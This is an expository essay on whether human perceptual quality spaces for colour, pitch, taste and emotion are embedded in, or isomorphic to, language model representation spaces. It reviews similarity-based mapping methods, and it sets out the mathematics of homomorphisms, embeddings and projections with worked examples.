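# Embedding versus isomorphism: when human quality structure is only part of a machine's representation

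## Quality spaces in people and representation spaces in machines

A quality space is a map of experienced qualities, such as colours, tones or tastes, in which distance stands for felt difference. The best-known example is the colour ring. People judge how alike pairs of hues look, and when a researcher places similar hues close together, they form a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. The relations of likeness and difference in such a map are the quality structure of colour.

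Researchers have found similar maps inside language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave colour codes to Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and measured how similar its internal states were for different colours. A two-dimensional map of those similarities showed a ring close to the human one. Two coordinates are enough to place a hue on the human ring, but each internal state of LLaMA-3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, which the model uses for everything it represents, including grammar and geography.

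An isomorphism is a match between two whole structures, with nothing left over on either side, while an embedding is a copy of one structure inside part of a larger one. Nobody could expect more than an embedding of the human colour map in the model, because the model has dimensions outside the part that matches. Whether person and machine share the structure of colour depends on what that structure includes. If it is only the ring of colours, the extra dimensions don't matter, but if it also includes a colour's place among everything else, they may spoil the match even if the ring matches well.

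LLaMA-3-8B is a favourable case, but not the only one. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, put colour names through an OpenAI model that turns text into 3,072 numbers, then reduced the result to three dimensions. The names fell in hue order around a stretched and bent loop. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used colour descriptions that people had written, some as fanciful as "garden's darkest night", and found only weak agreement between six models and a standard perceptual colour space. The scores ran from 0 to about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match.

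Regularities in text can produce circles, which makes it less surprising that a program without eyes holds a colour ring. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together in writing depends only on the time between them, and that this is enough to arrange the months in a ring.

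### From judgments to a map

Quality spaces start from judgments of similarity. In a 1954 study, the psychologist Gösta Ekman had 31 people rate every pair among 14 colours from 0 (no similarity) to 4 (identical). RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language, describes the averaged ratings, divided by 4 so that they run from 0 to 1. Subtracting each one from 1 converts similarity to dissimilarity. The resulting 91 numbers, one for each pair, fill a table with a row and a column for each colour, like the chart of distances between towns in a road atlas.

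Multidimensional scaling turns such a table into a map. A computer places one point per colour, compares the distances between the points with the numbers in the table, and shifts the points until the misfit is as small as it can make it. In the version that Singh and Chopra used, the misfit is

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(d_{ij}-\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\right)^2,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the table's entry for items $i$ and $j$, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their positions on the map. Only the distances count: anyone could turn the finished map round or flip it over and it would record the same structure. The researcher also chooses how many dimensions the map has, and a map with too few will misplace some items.

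Ekman's colours ran from violet, at 434 nanometres, to red, at 674. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the wavelength scale, but people find them rather similar. A straight line can't place its ends next to each other, so the map closes into a ring. In *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, Paßler and Doerig (2024) take this ring as evidence that a quality space need not have the same structure as the physical quantity behind it.

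For pitch, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) used 55 people's similarity ratings for pairs among 25 tones, spaced one semitone apart over two octaves. Rated similarity fell as the tones moved apart, then jumped at twelve semitones, the octave, where the note has the same name. Shepard had argued in *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch* (1982) that a straight scale accounts for the similarity of neighbouring tones but misses special intervals such as the octave. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, accounts for both. It makes one full turn per octave, so each note lies close to its namesake an octave below (Acoustics Today, 2010). Shepard went on to describe more elaborate helical structures in four and five dimensions, so even the human structure used in a comparison with a machine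 may not have one settled shape.

The classic map of taste is a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, whose corners are sweet, sour, salty and bitter. It needs three dimensions because four points on a flat page can't all be equally far apart. Taste research also uses a different kind of data. In the data that Marjieh and colleagues reused, people tried ten flavours, including salt, sugar and quinine, and the experimenters counted how often they mistook one for another. Flavours that people confuse more often count as more alike.

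Not everyone accepts that similarity is a kind of distance. A distance is the same in both directions, and the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments break rules like these, an objection that *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) discusses. A researcher's assumptions can also shape a map of a quality space. Paßler and Doerig recount that the psychologist Hans Henning, who arrived at a prism-shaped odour space in 1916, had assumed six primary odours from the start, based on impressions that he and two collaborators gathered on a walk through a botanical garden. The number of dimensions of odour is still disputed.

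### From activations to a map

Researchers who look inside a model start from numbers instead of judgments. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. With these numbers as coordinates, each vector is a point, and the space of all such points is the model's representation space. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) similarly describes a brain region as a space with one dimension per neuron, in which every pattern of activity is a point.

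Singh and Chopra used prompts of the form "The description of color given as #9B081A", where the code specifies a colour. At every layer, they took the last token's vector for each colour and computed 1 minus the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors. The result is 0 when two vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens. This gave a table of the same form as Ekman's for each layer, which they turned into a map with multidimensional scaling. The ring was clearest in the early-middle layers and faded later. Only the code changed between prompts, so little besides colour could separate the vectors, whereas ordinary text rarely varies in colour alone.

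Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how closely a model's representation matches human judgments, rather than relying on whether a ring looks right to the eye. It correlates two dissimilarity tables for the same items. Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of red and orange at 1, red and blue at 7, and orange and blue at 9, while a model's vectors give 0.02, 0.10 and 0.13. The units differ, but both tables put the three pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation, which depends only on order, is 1, the maximum. A value near 0 would mean that the order in one table doesn't help predict the order in the other.

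Kriegeskorte and Kievit explain that RSA is attractive because nobody has to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit of a computer model. RSA reduces each system to a table of distances between items, and these tables have the same format whether they come from brains, behaviour or machines. It does assume that the items correspond, so that my response to the red patch is matched with yours. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, drop that assumption and use a program to search for the best pairing of colours from the distances alone.

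### Experience, reports, brains and machines

People's experiences, their reports, their brain activity and a machine's activations are easy to confuse. No study measures experience itself. Ekman's ratings are reports, and so are the judgments that Kawakita and colleagues collected on 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people. Paßler and Doerig acknowledge this. They use a quality space as a stand-in for the structure of experience, assuming that reports follow experience closely enough under normal conditions.

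That assumption is reasonable, but Kawakita and colleagues warn that similarity judgments may draw on concepts as well as on how things look. In an experiment in *A Semantic Space of Color Names*, three people learned invented three-letter names for 20 colours, then rated the differences between the colours while seeing only the names. After enough training, their ratings formed the full hue circle. People's reports can therefore have this structure even when no colours are in view. The participants may well have pictured the colours, though, so the result does not show that reports are independent of experience.

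In *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, Brouwer and Heeger (2009) scanned five people viewing eight colours and tried to identify each colour from brain activity alone. They succeeded most often with activity from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But perceptually similar colours evoked the most similar patterns only in V4 and VO1, two areas further along. Activity in a brain area can therefore carry plenty of information about colour without matching the similarities people perceive, and the same could be true of a layer in a language model.

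A machine's output also differs from its inner states. Marjieh and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and two earlier OpenAI models for similarity ratings, with three human ratings as examples in each prompt, and GPT-4's colour ratings correlated at 0.89 with people's. That result is evidence about the text a model produces, whereas Singh and Chopra measured activations. Neither result implies the other, since a model might give human-like ratings without a ring in any one layer. Studies also differ in what they use to represent human perception. Loyola and colleagues compared activations with CIELAB, a colour-measurement standard whose formula approximates the differences people see, rather than with anyone's judgments.

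### Structuralism about experience

One reason to take structure seriously is that people can describe how blue looks only by comparing it with other colours, for example by saying that it is closer to purple than to orange. Structuralism about experience goes further and claims that such relations make an experience what it is, so that to experience blue is just to be in a state with the right similarities to and differences from other experiences. A critic can object that blue might have a character of its own, even if people can describe it only through comparison. A structuralist can reply that nobody could describe or check a character that made no difference to any comparison. Holists, who include some structuralists, add that the whole structure fixes each quality, so a change anywhere in the structure can affect every quality.

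Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, separate structuralism, as a claim about the nature of experience, from the practice of using similarity structure to find where in the brain experience arises. The contrast between V4 and V1 is useful for that practice even if structuralism is false. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, distinguish structure that belongs to experience from structure that merely describes it. Doubling every distance in a colour map gives numbers that still describe colour, though nothing in experience has doubled. They argue that a structure belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience changes exactly when the structure breaks.

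The colour ring raises the question of whether a language model and people share the same structure. Even if their rings matched, that couldn't settle whether the model experiences anything. Kawakita and colleagues treat a structural match between two people as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, and everyone already grants that both people have experiences. Singh and Chopra also decline to read their result as evidence of human-like perception. Structuralism implies only a conditional claim here, that if a model had experiences, the relations among them would determine which experiences they were.

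### Two meanings of "local"

The word "local" causes confusion in this debate because it can refer either to how much of a system a comparison covers or to the scale at which it compares items. A researcher can compare only part of the system, such as colour, or everything the person or model represents. The researcher can also work at small scale, checking each item's nearest neighbours (is orange next to red?), or at large scale, checking the layout of all the items. These two choices are independent, so a comparison of the entire colour ring and nothing else is large scale even though it covers only part of the system. Fleming and Shea use "localist" in a third sense, for theories that place the basis of conscious experience in the brain's sensory areas.

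Comparisons of colour-blind and typical vision show that large-scale and small-scale results can diverge widely. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, the two groups' ratings correlate at 0.57, which indicates fair agreement in overall layout. But when a program had to pair the groups' colours from the distances alone, which depends on finer detail, it matched only 7.5 per cent correctly, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing. Both figures come from colour alone, so the number of other domains in a comparison does not explain the gap.

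## How embedding differs from isomorphism and from projection

In mathematical logic, a structure is a set of items together with relations or functions on those items. Kleiner and Ludwig apply this definition to conscious experience. Logicians call the set of items the domain, and a structure with domain $A$ and relations $R_1$ to $R_m$ is

$$\mathcal{A}=(A;\,R_1,\dots,R_m).$$

A small example has a domain of four hues, red, yellow, green and blue, and one relation, "next to on the colour ring". The relation holds between red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red, but not between red and green or between yellow and blue.

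A metric space is a richer structure. It has a function $d$ that gives every pair of points a distance, which is zero only from a point to itself. The distance must also be the same in both directions and never longer than a route through a third point, two rules that Tversky thought human judgments break. Kleiner and Ludwig work through a weaker but still useful structure, which orders colours by how similar they look to a single reference colour. It needs no numbers, only judgments that one colour is less similar to the reference than another. The same colours can therefore belong to several structures, and a model might match one of them but not another.

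### Maps that preserve relations

A homomorphism is a map $h$ from one structure to another that preserves relations. If $S$ is the relation in the second structure that corresponds to $R$ in the first, then

$$R(a,b)\;\Rightarrow\;S(h(a),h(b)).$$

Homomorphism is a loose condition. If a machine has four states, each next to every other, then sending each hue to its own state is a homomorphism, because neighbouring hues go to neighbouring states. But red and green also become neighbours, so the ring structure is lost. A homomorphism can also merge items. If the relation among some greys is "at least as dark as", sending them all to a single grey preserves it, since every grey is at least as dark as itself.

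An embedding avoids both problems. It sends different items to different items, and the relation holds in the second structure exactly when it holds in the first:

$$R(a,b)\iff S(h(a),h(b)).$$

Suppose a machine has six states. Four form a ring, and the other two, which stand for a noun and a verb, are not adjacent to any other state. Mapping the hues to the states of the ring in order is an embedding.

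An isomorphism is an embedding that reaches every item in the second structure. Deleting the noun and verb states would make the same map an isomorphism. The philosophers Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021), in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, define an isomorphism as a homomorphism that pairs the items off one to one. This definition is slightly too broad, because the machine whose four states are all neighbours would qualify without having a ring. To rule it out, the definition must also require that items be neighbours in the first structure whenever their counterparts are neighbours in the second.

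When the structures are metric spaces, the strictest version is an isometric embedding, which keeps every distance exactly:

$$d_B(h(a),h(b))=d_A(a,b).$$

A square drawn on the floor of a room is an example of an embedding. Its corners are as far apart in the room as on the floor, although the room has many points that are not on the floor.

A structure can also be isomorphic to itself in more than one way. If the four hues are evenly spaced around a circle, a quarter turn moves red to yellow, yellow to green and so on without changing any distance. Eight maps preserve all the distances: four turns (counting the one that moves nothing) and four reflections. So if the ring embeds in a model, it embeds in eight ways onto the same four states, and the distances alone don't determine which state stands for red.

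Mathematicians call these maps automorphisms. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, points out that structuralism about a domain requires it to have only one automorphism, the map that leaves everything in place. If relations fix each experience, no two experiences can be interchangeable. An evenly spaced ring doesn't meet this requirement, but real colour experience may. Kleiner notes that CIELAB, the standard colour space, is far from uniform and may lack the symmetries people expect of it.

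### Structures that embed in each other

*Siblings of an $\aleph_0$-categorical relational structure* (2018) notes that two finite structures are isomorphic if each embeds in the other. A one-to-one map can't fit a larger finite set into a smaller one, so the two structures must have the same number of items, and each embedding therefore reaches every item in the other structure. Infinite structures can embed in each other without being isomorphic.

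Two infinite structures can each embed in the other without being isomorphic. *Equimorphy* (2014) gives an example using the rational numbers (all the fractions) in their usual order and a second structure that adds one extra point above them all. The rationals embed in the second structure unchanged. The second structure embeds in the rationals by a map that sends each rational $x$ to $x/(1+|x|)$, which squeezes them all between −1 and 1 without changing their order, and sends the extra point to 1. The two structures are not isomorphic because only the second has a largest item.

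This complication can't arise within experiments, because they compare a finite list of colours. It could arise for a claim about whole spaces of experience, if those are continuous. With language models, we only need to consider embedding in one direction, because a two-dimensional colour map might fit into a space of 4,096 dimensions, but the larger space can't fit into the map with its distances intact.

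### Isomorphism onto the image

Consciousness researchers often use the word "isomorphism" for something weaker than the mathematical definition. According to Kleiner, they usually mean an isomorphism onto the image, which is the set of items that the map reaches. Every embedding is an isomorphism in this sense. For example, the hues are isomorphic to the four states in the six-state machine's ring, and the map leaves out the noun and verb states.

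Kleiner explains this usage by saying that the physical side has both more elements and more relations than experience does. The noun and verb states are extra elements, which a comparison of colours can ignore. Extra relations hold between the matched items themselves. For example, two brain states that correspond to red and yellow also differ in their electrical properties. A strict homomorphism needs the same number and kinds of relations on both sides, so someone has to decide which physical relations to count. A language model's surplus dimensions can add both elements and relations, because they make room for states unrelated to colour and can also add differences between the colour states.

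Researchers also disagree about which way the map should run. Fink and colleagues map neural states to experiences, and they allow the map to be many-to-one because different brain states can underlie the same experience. For example, someone who has lost some neurons may still see colours as before. Language models raise a similar issue, since the word "red" produces different activation vectors in different sentences.

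Kleiner prefers to map experiences to physical states. A mathematical function must assign a target to every item in its source, but some neural mechanisms are irrelevant to experience and have no target. A map from brain to experience would therefore have to be partial, leaving out some neural states. It would also have to leave out some physical relations, because they have no counterpart in experience. Kleiner objects that a homomorphism that is partial in both ways always exists, so the claim that there is one is trivial.

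For example, suppose a model has a single state for both red and green, so it can't contain the ring of four hues. One can still map that state to red, leave out all the other states, and ignore any relation the map doesn't preserve. This breaks no rule, and a map like this exists for any system. An embedding goes from the hues to the model's states and must send red and green to different states, so the model fails, as it should.

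Fink and colleagues partly answer this by requiring the map to cover every experience and preserve the structure of experience, which rules out a map that reaches only red. With those requirements, the two proposals are close. If the relations hold in both directions, choosing one neural state for each experience turns the many-to-one map into the kind of embedding Kleiner wants. The map's direction also doesn't affect Kleiner's separate argument that structure-preserving maps do not explain experience.

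### Two ways to contain the colour ring

The claim that a model contains the colour ring can mean two things. On the full-space reading, distances between the model's colour vectors reproduce the human distances when computed from all the model's dimensions. On the projected reading, they do so only after the vectors are projected onto selected directions. If $h(a)$ is the model's vector for hue $a$ and $P$ is the projection, the human distance between $a$ and $b$ corresponds to $\lVert h(a)-h(b)\rVert$ on the full-space reading and to $\lVert P\,h(a)-P\,h(b)\rVert$ on the projected reading.

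To see how far apart these can be, place red at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (0, −1). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance is 2 between neighbouring hues and 4 between opposite ones. Now give the model a third dimension, which records some fact about colours unrelated to hue, with the value 0 for red and green and 3 for yellow and blue. The squared distance from red to yellow becomes

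$$(1-0)^2+(0-1)^2+(0-3)^2=11,$$

while the distance from red to green stays at 4. All four neighbouring pairs are now at 11 and both opposite pairs at 4, so the hues that people find least alike are the closest in the model. Drop the third coordinate, and the hues form a perfect ring again.

For this model, RSA would give a rank correlation of 1 with the human table if it used projected distances, and −1 if it used full-space distances.

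The third dimension does this damage only because it separates some hues from others. If its value were 3 for all four hues, every distance would be the same as before. In general, for any two vectors $x$ and $y$ and any projection $P$ at right angles onto a subspace,

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\lVert P(x-y)\rVert^2+\lVert (I-P)(x-y)\rVert^2,$$

where $I-P$ keeps exactly what $P$ discards. The squared distance is the part inside the subspace plus a remainder. For red and yellow that is 2 + 9, and for red and green 4 + 0. The remainder is never negative, so a projection of this kind can shorten distances but not lengthen them. It can even shorten them to zero. Two states that differ only in the discarded directions land on the same point.

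How the remainder varies from pair to pair matters more than its size. Suppose each hue has its own extra dimension instead of a shared third one, with a value of about 2.12 on that dimension and 0 on the other hues' dimensions. This adds 9 to the squared distance between every pair. The order of the distances stays the same, although opposite hues are now only slightly farther apart than neighbours.

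| Values outside the ring's plane | Squared distance, neighbours | Squared distance, opposites | Order of distances | Opposite distance as a multiple of neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or the same for every hue | 2 | 4 | as in people | 1.41 |
| 0 for red and green, 3 for yellow and blue | 11 | 4 | reversed | 0.60 |
| A separate dimension for each hue | 11 | 13 | as in people | 1.09 |

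Cosine dissimilarity, which Singh and Chopra used, behaves a little differently because it depends on angles measured from the origin. Giving every hue an extra coordinate of 3 cuts the dissimilarity of neighbours from 1 to 0.1 and that of opposites from 2 to 0.2, which preserves their order and ratio. If the extra coordinate is 0 for red and green but 3 for yellow and blue, neighbours stay at 1 and red and green stay at 2, but yellow and blue drop to 0.2 and become the most similar pair. So even the full-space reading is incomplete without a specified distance measure.

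A match on the projected reading is still an embedding, but into a different structure, whose items are the model's states and whose distances are measured only within the chosen plane. Mathematics doesn't determine whether that structure or the full one is the model's own, or which plane to project onto. Principal component analysis, a common way to choose a projection, keeps the directions in which the points vary most. In the model with the values 0, 3, 0 and 3, the points vary most along the third dimension, so a two-dimensional projection would keep that dimension and drop one of the two directions in the ring's plane. A researcher would find the ring in this model only by searching for it.

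### What the two readings look like in practice

Modell and colleagues provide evidence that the difference matters in real models. They compared vectors for colours and dates with circles, and vectors for years with a line, and found that they tended to need a low-dimensional projection before the distances plausibly matched. They doubt the usual explanation, that the discarded directions hold mostly noise, because those directions often show clear structure of their own. Their best explanation is that similarity of meaning is much richer than a simple circle. If that is right, the projected reading suits these vectors better than the full-space one.

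A two-dimensional plot can also make a shape look simpler than it is. Earlier researchers plotted two dimensions of the representations in Mistral 7B, a language model, and found rings for the months and the days of the week. When Modell and colleagues added a third dimension, they saw that the rings curve into it.

Multidimensional scaling, the method behind Singh and Chopra's colour ring, works from distances computed with all the dimensions, so it is not a projection in this sense. Given the four hues with the values 0, 3, 0 and 3, it would place red beside green and yellow beside blue, and the hue circle would not appear. A ring produced by scaling is therefore better evidence for the full-space reading than a ring in a chosen plane, if the flat map fits the distances well.

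How well the human and model structures match is a separate question, and Singh and Chopra scored it in two ways that can give different results. The first applied RSA to the full activation dissimilarities. The second compared only the two-dimensional maps, using Procrustes analysis, which rotates or flips one map to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. For taste, the maps matched well at the best layers, but the RSA scores were lower than for colour, pitch or emotion. Singh and Chopra conclude that the models capture the overall arrangement of tastes but are less precise about individual pairs. Reducing the maps to two dimensions may have contributed to this result, since the classic taste tetrahedron needs three.

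### Straight lines and curved paths

So far, distance has meant the length of a straight line, but we can also measure it along a curve. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring hues are 1.41 apart in a straight line and 1.57 apart round the circle. Opposite hues are 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 apart round the circle. Both measures put the pairs in the same order, but opposite hues are 1.41 times as far apart as neighbouring hues in a straight line and twice as far apart round the circle.

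On a bent ring, straight-line distance and distance along the ring can also disagree about which hues are closer. In the earlier model with the values 0, 3, 0 and 3, the hues between the four can be filled in so that the third coordinate varies smoothly as $3\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is a hue's angle round the ring. The hues then form a loop that climbs from red to yellow, descends to green, climbs to blue and descends to red. Along the loop, red is about 3.5 from yellow and about 7 from green, which matches the human order without dropping any dimension. Straight-line distance puts red closer to green than to yellow because the line from red to green cuts through a region with no hues.

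The match is still not exact, because the loop is steepest at orange, halfway up, and a small step in hue there covers about three times the length it covers at red.

Modell and colleagues give a condition under which lengths along a curve can be trusted. They treat a feature such as colour or date as a metric space, and suppose that it corresponds continuously and one to one with a curve of unit-length vectors in the model. They also suppose that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors is a smooth function $g$ of the squared distance between the values, and that it falls as that distance grows. They prove that the length of any path along the model's curve is then

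$$L_{\text{model}}=\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;L_{\text{feature}},$$

where $g'(0)$ is the slope of $g$ at zero distance. The square root is the same for every path, so the model's curve preserves all the feature's path lengths up to a choice of unit. Nothing in the proof requires similarities between distant values to behave well.

To estimate these lengths, Modell and colleagues linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links along the shortest route. For the dates of the year, the estimates correlated at 0.97 with distances round a circle, even though cosine similarity did not track the distance between dates that were far apart. For colours, they call the match only weakly plausible. They also warn that one false link between distant parts of a curve acts as a short cut and can cause enormous errors.

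### How strict the match has to be

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, represents twentieth-century years in a way that matches an ordinary timeline in order but not in spacing, which is a stricter standard. Modell and colleagues found the years in almost perfect order along a curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart than earlier ones. When they replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of the model's release, the lengths along the curve fitted with a correlation of 0.99. The ordinary and logarithmic timelines put the years in the same order, so both give the same rank correlation.

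For distances between pairs, there are three standards that a comparison might use. The weakest asks only that the pairs come in the same order:

$$d_A(a,b)<d_A(c,e)\iff d_B(h(a),h(b))<d_B(h(c),h(e)).$$

To embed a structure whose only relation is "this pair is closer together than that pair", a map $h$ must preserve the order of distances, which gives a rank correlation of 1. A stricter standard also preserves their ratios, so that $d_B(h(a),h(b))=k\,d_A(a,b)$ with the same positive $k$ for every pair. An isometric embedding is stricter still and requires $k=1$. Each of these standards can apply to an embedding or an isomorphism, because the standard determines only how much detail about distance the map must preserve.

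A comparison between people and machines should not require exact distances to be preserved, because the units on both sides are arbitrary. Requiring ratios of distances to be preserved is more reasonable, but it assumes that the ratios between human colour differences are well established. *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* reports that colour space still has no generally accepted perceptual metric.

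Small colour differences are the best understood. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, eight people each completed about 12,000 trials, picking the odd one out of three coloured objects. All the colours had equal luminance. Around each colour, the smallest differences people could detect fitted ordinary flat geometry. A long-standing hypothesis is that a large difference is the sum of such small differences along the shortest path between two colours, which would make human colour distance a length along a curved surface. These measurements make it possible to test that hypothesis for colours of equal luminance, but do not test it on their own.

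Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025) builds on earlier work on lightness, which found that people judge a large difference to be smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up. Its crowdsourced experiments found the same effect between green and pink and between blue and orange. The length of a path always equals the sum of the lengths of its parts, so path length can't reproduce these judgments exactly. It could still rank the differences correctly if large differences shrink by the same rule everywhere.

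*Categorical colour geometry* describes geometries that rest on weaker relations than a full metric, such as whether one colour lies between two others. A comparison based on betweenness would count a model as a match if it preserved that relation, even if it got the sizes of the differences wrong. Of the three standards, order is the strictest that the human data clearly support at present. The model that has a separate dimension for each hue meets this standard, but the one in which red is closer to green than to yellow does not.

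## Where human quality structure appears inside language and vision models

Some researchers compare human judgments with distances across all of a model's dimensions, while others first project, reweight or prune those dimensions. The second method usually matches human judgments more closely, partly because researchers fit it to the human data. The most informative studies apply both methods to the same vectors, so that only the treatment of the dimensions changes.

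### Colour in language models

The gap between the two approaches was already wide in 2021, when language models were much smaller. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, took the 18 most common colour words from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. They placed each word in CIELAB at the average position of the chips that people called by that name. They then took the word's vectors from three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, averaging over simple sentences about coloured objects. With all the dimensions included, the rank correlation with CIELAB was only 0.24 in BERT's best layer and 0.23 in ELECTRA's. (They used Kendall's version, which usually gives smaller numbers than the more common Spearman version.)

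Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map, which computes each CIELAB coordinate as a weighted sum of the model's dimensions. On chips left out of the fitting, the map explained about three-quarters of the variance in CIELAB position, even after they subtracted the score for shuffled colours. This was a fairly easy test, because neighbouring chips have similar mixtures of names and therefore similar vectors. Still, BERT's vectors clearly contained a good deal of colour structure that distances in the full space mostly did not reflect. About 30 to 40 of the model's 1,024 dimensions were enough to explain 70 per cent of the variance.

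Larger models did better on the full-space comparison but hardly differed on the linear map. From the smallest BERT to the largest, the best full-space correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.24, while the best linear-map score rose from 0.73 to 0.76. The smallest model already contained the colour information, but that information had little effect on the overall distances.

Newer models still show weak full-space agreement when the wording varies. Loyola and colleagues tested five text-only models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on samples of 122 plain English colour descriptions, such as "dull teal". The best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26 on a measure that compares two whole tables of similarities, where 1 is a perfect match. Descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", scored 0.31 to 0.41, while those without one scored 0.07 to 0.10.

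Yet a simple linear classifier separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 6 of Mistral-7B. Such a classifier needs only one useful direction, so it can succeed even where distances in the full space carry little information about colour. Loyola and colleagues argue that layers with better alignment also support better classification, but only 12.5 per cent of the 120 correlations they computed were significant.

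Part of the shortfall may come from CIELAB itself. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, CIELAB distances between 93 colours correlate at 0.71 with the ratings of people with typical colour vision. A model could therefore match people exactly and still get less than a perfect score against CIELAB. GPT-4's written ratings correlate more closely with people's ratings than CIELAB does, at 0.77.

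Singh and Chopra avoided this problem by comparing activations directly with human similarity data. Their RSA scores for colour show a match across the full space. In LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B, agreement peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell. Qwen-3-4B showed the same pattern, except that agreement recovered briefly in its deeper layers.

They probably found a clearer match than Loyola and colleagues did partly because their prompts differed only in the colour code. People's descriptions also differ in length, tone and the objects they mention, all of which affect the distances between vectors. The two studies also used different models and measures, so the wording may not be the whole explanation.

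### Pitch, taste and emotion

Singh and Chopra ran the same analysis on pitch, taste and emotion. For pitch, the prompts gave each tone's frequency in hertz, and the clearest maps showed a smooth arc from low tones to high ones. The arc keeps neighbouring tones together but, unlike Shepard's helix, does not also bring tones an octave apart close to each other, so the models may have captured only the simpler part of human pitch structure.

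Taste is harder to interpret because its two-dimensional maps match well, but its RSA scores are lower and noisier than those of the other domains. The match may exist only after projection. However, the maps weren't chosen to make the model fit the human data. Scaling reduces the human distances and the model's distances separately, so each map loses whatever two dimensions can't represent. A high Procrustes score shows that these simplified maps agree, which is a weaker result than finding a plane in the model that preserves the human distances.

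Noise is at least as likely an explanation. The taste data cover ten flavours, which make 45 pairs, whereas the 25 tones make 300. With only 45 pairs, a few unusual ones can change a rank correlation considerably. Procrustes scores also tend to be higher with so few items. Two random scatters of ten points with the same overall size would have an average RSA score of 0 but an average Procrustes score of about 0.4, because rotating one to fit the other always finds some agreement.

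Singh and Chopra could help separate these explanations by applying RSA to distances measured on the two-dimensional maps. If the taste score rose sharply, the low full-space score would be due to the discarded dimensions. If it stayed low, the difference would come from the scoring methods or the small sample.

The human structure of emotion has two main dimensions, valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how excited or calm it is). In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) ran Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions through Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They measured the distance between two emotions by how accurately a simple classifier could separate their activation vectors, then used these distances to make a two-dimensional map for each layer. In 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, the maps matched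 human ratings of valence and arousal significantly better than shuffled labels did.

Each classifier can weight the dimensions to suit its own pair of emotions, so this is not quite a full-space comparison. Choi and Weber report that their main findings also hold with cosine distances, which use all the dimensions without any fitting. They kept only the comments whose emotion the model had named correctly, fewer than one in five, so the maps may be tidier than those from a full sample.

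Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for a projected match instead. For each of 27 emotions, they averaged Llama 3.1-8B's activations over texts expressing that emotion and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They then fitted two directions to the model's own valence and arousal ratings of the emotion words. Positions along these directions correlated with the ratings at 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. They got similar results with two Qwen models, and human ratings worked about as well as the models' own.

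With only 27 emotions, though, a close fit is easy. Sun and colleagues ran a stronger test on new items. They placed 44,728 English words along the same two directions and compared the positions with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. Shifting the activations along these directions also changed the emotional tone of the text, which bears on whether the model uses the structure.

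### Why text produces these shapes

Karkada and colleagues traced the ring of months to how often months occur together in text, and their theory also predicts what lies outside the ring's plane. They proved their results for simple models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from counts of which words appear near each other. Suppose that some words sit at equal intervals round a cycle, at positions $x$ from −1 to 1, and that co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance. If the model has enough dimensions, the principal components of the word vectors come in pairs,

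$$a_n\cos(\pi n x),\quad a_n\sin(\pi n x),\qquad a_n^2\propto\frac{1}{1+\pi^2\sigma^2n^2},$$

where $n$ is 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a larger $\sigma$ means that co-occurrence falls off more slowly.

The pair with $n=1$ forms a circle. The pair with $n=2$ goes round twice in each cycle, the pair with $n=3$ goes round three times, and each successive pair has less variance. Adding up the terms shows that, with many words, the circle accounts for at most $6/\pi^2$, or about 61 per cent, of the variance. Its share is smaller when co-occurrence falls off quickly. So even in this idealised case, at least 39 per cent of the variance lies in surplus dimensions.

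These surplus dimensions change the ratios between distances but not their order, as in the earlier example with a separate dimension for each hue. In the theory, the squared distance between two words in the full space depends only on how far apart they are on the cycle, and it grows with that separation. The full space therefore ranks pairs of words by distance exactly as the ring does.
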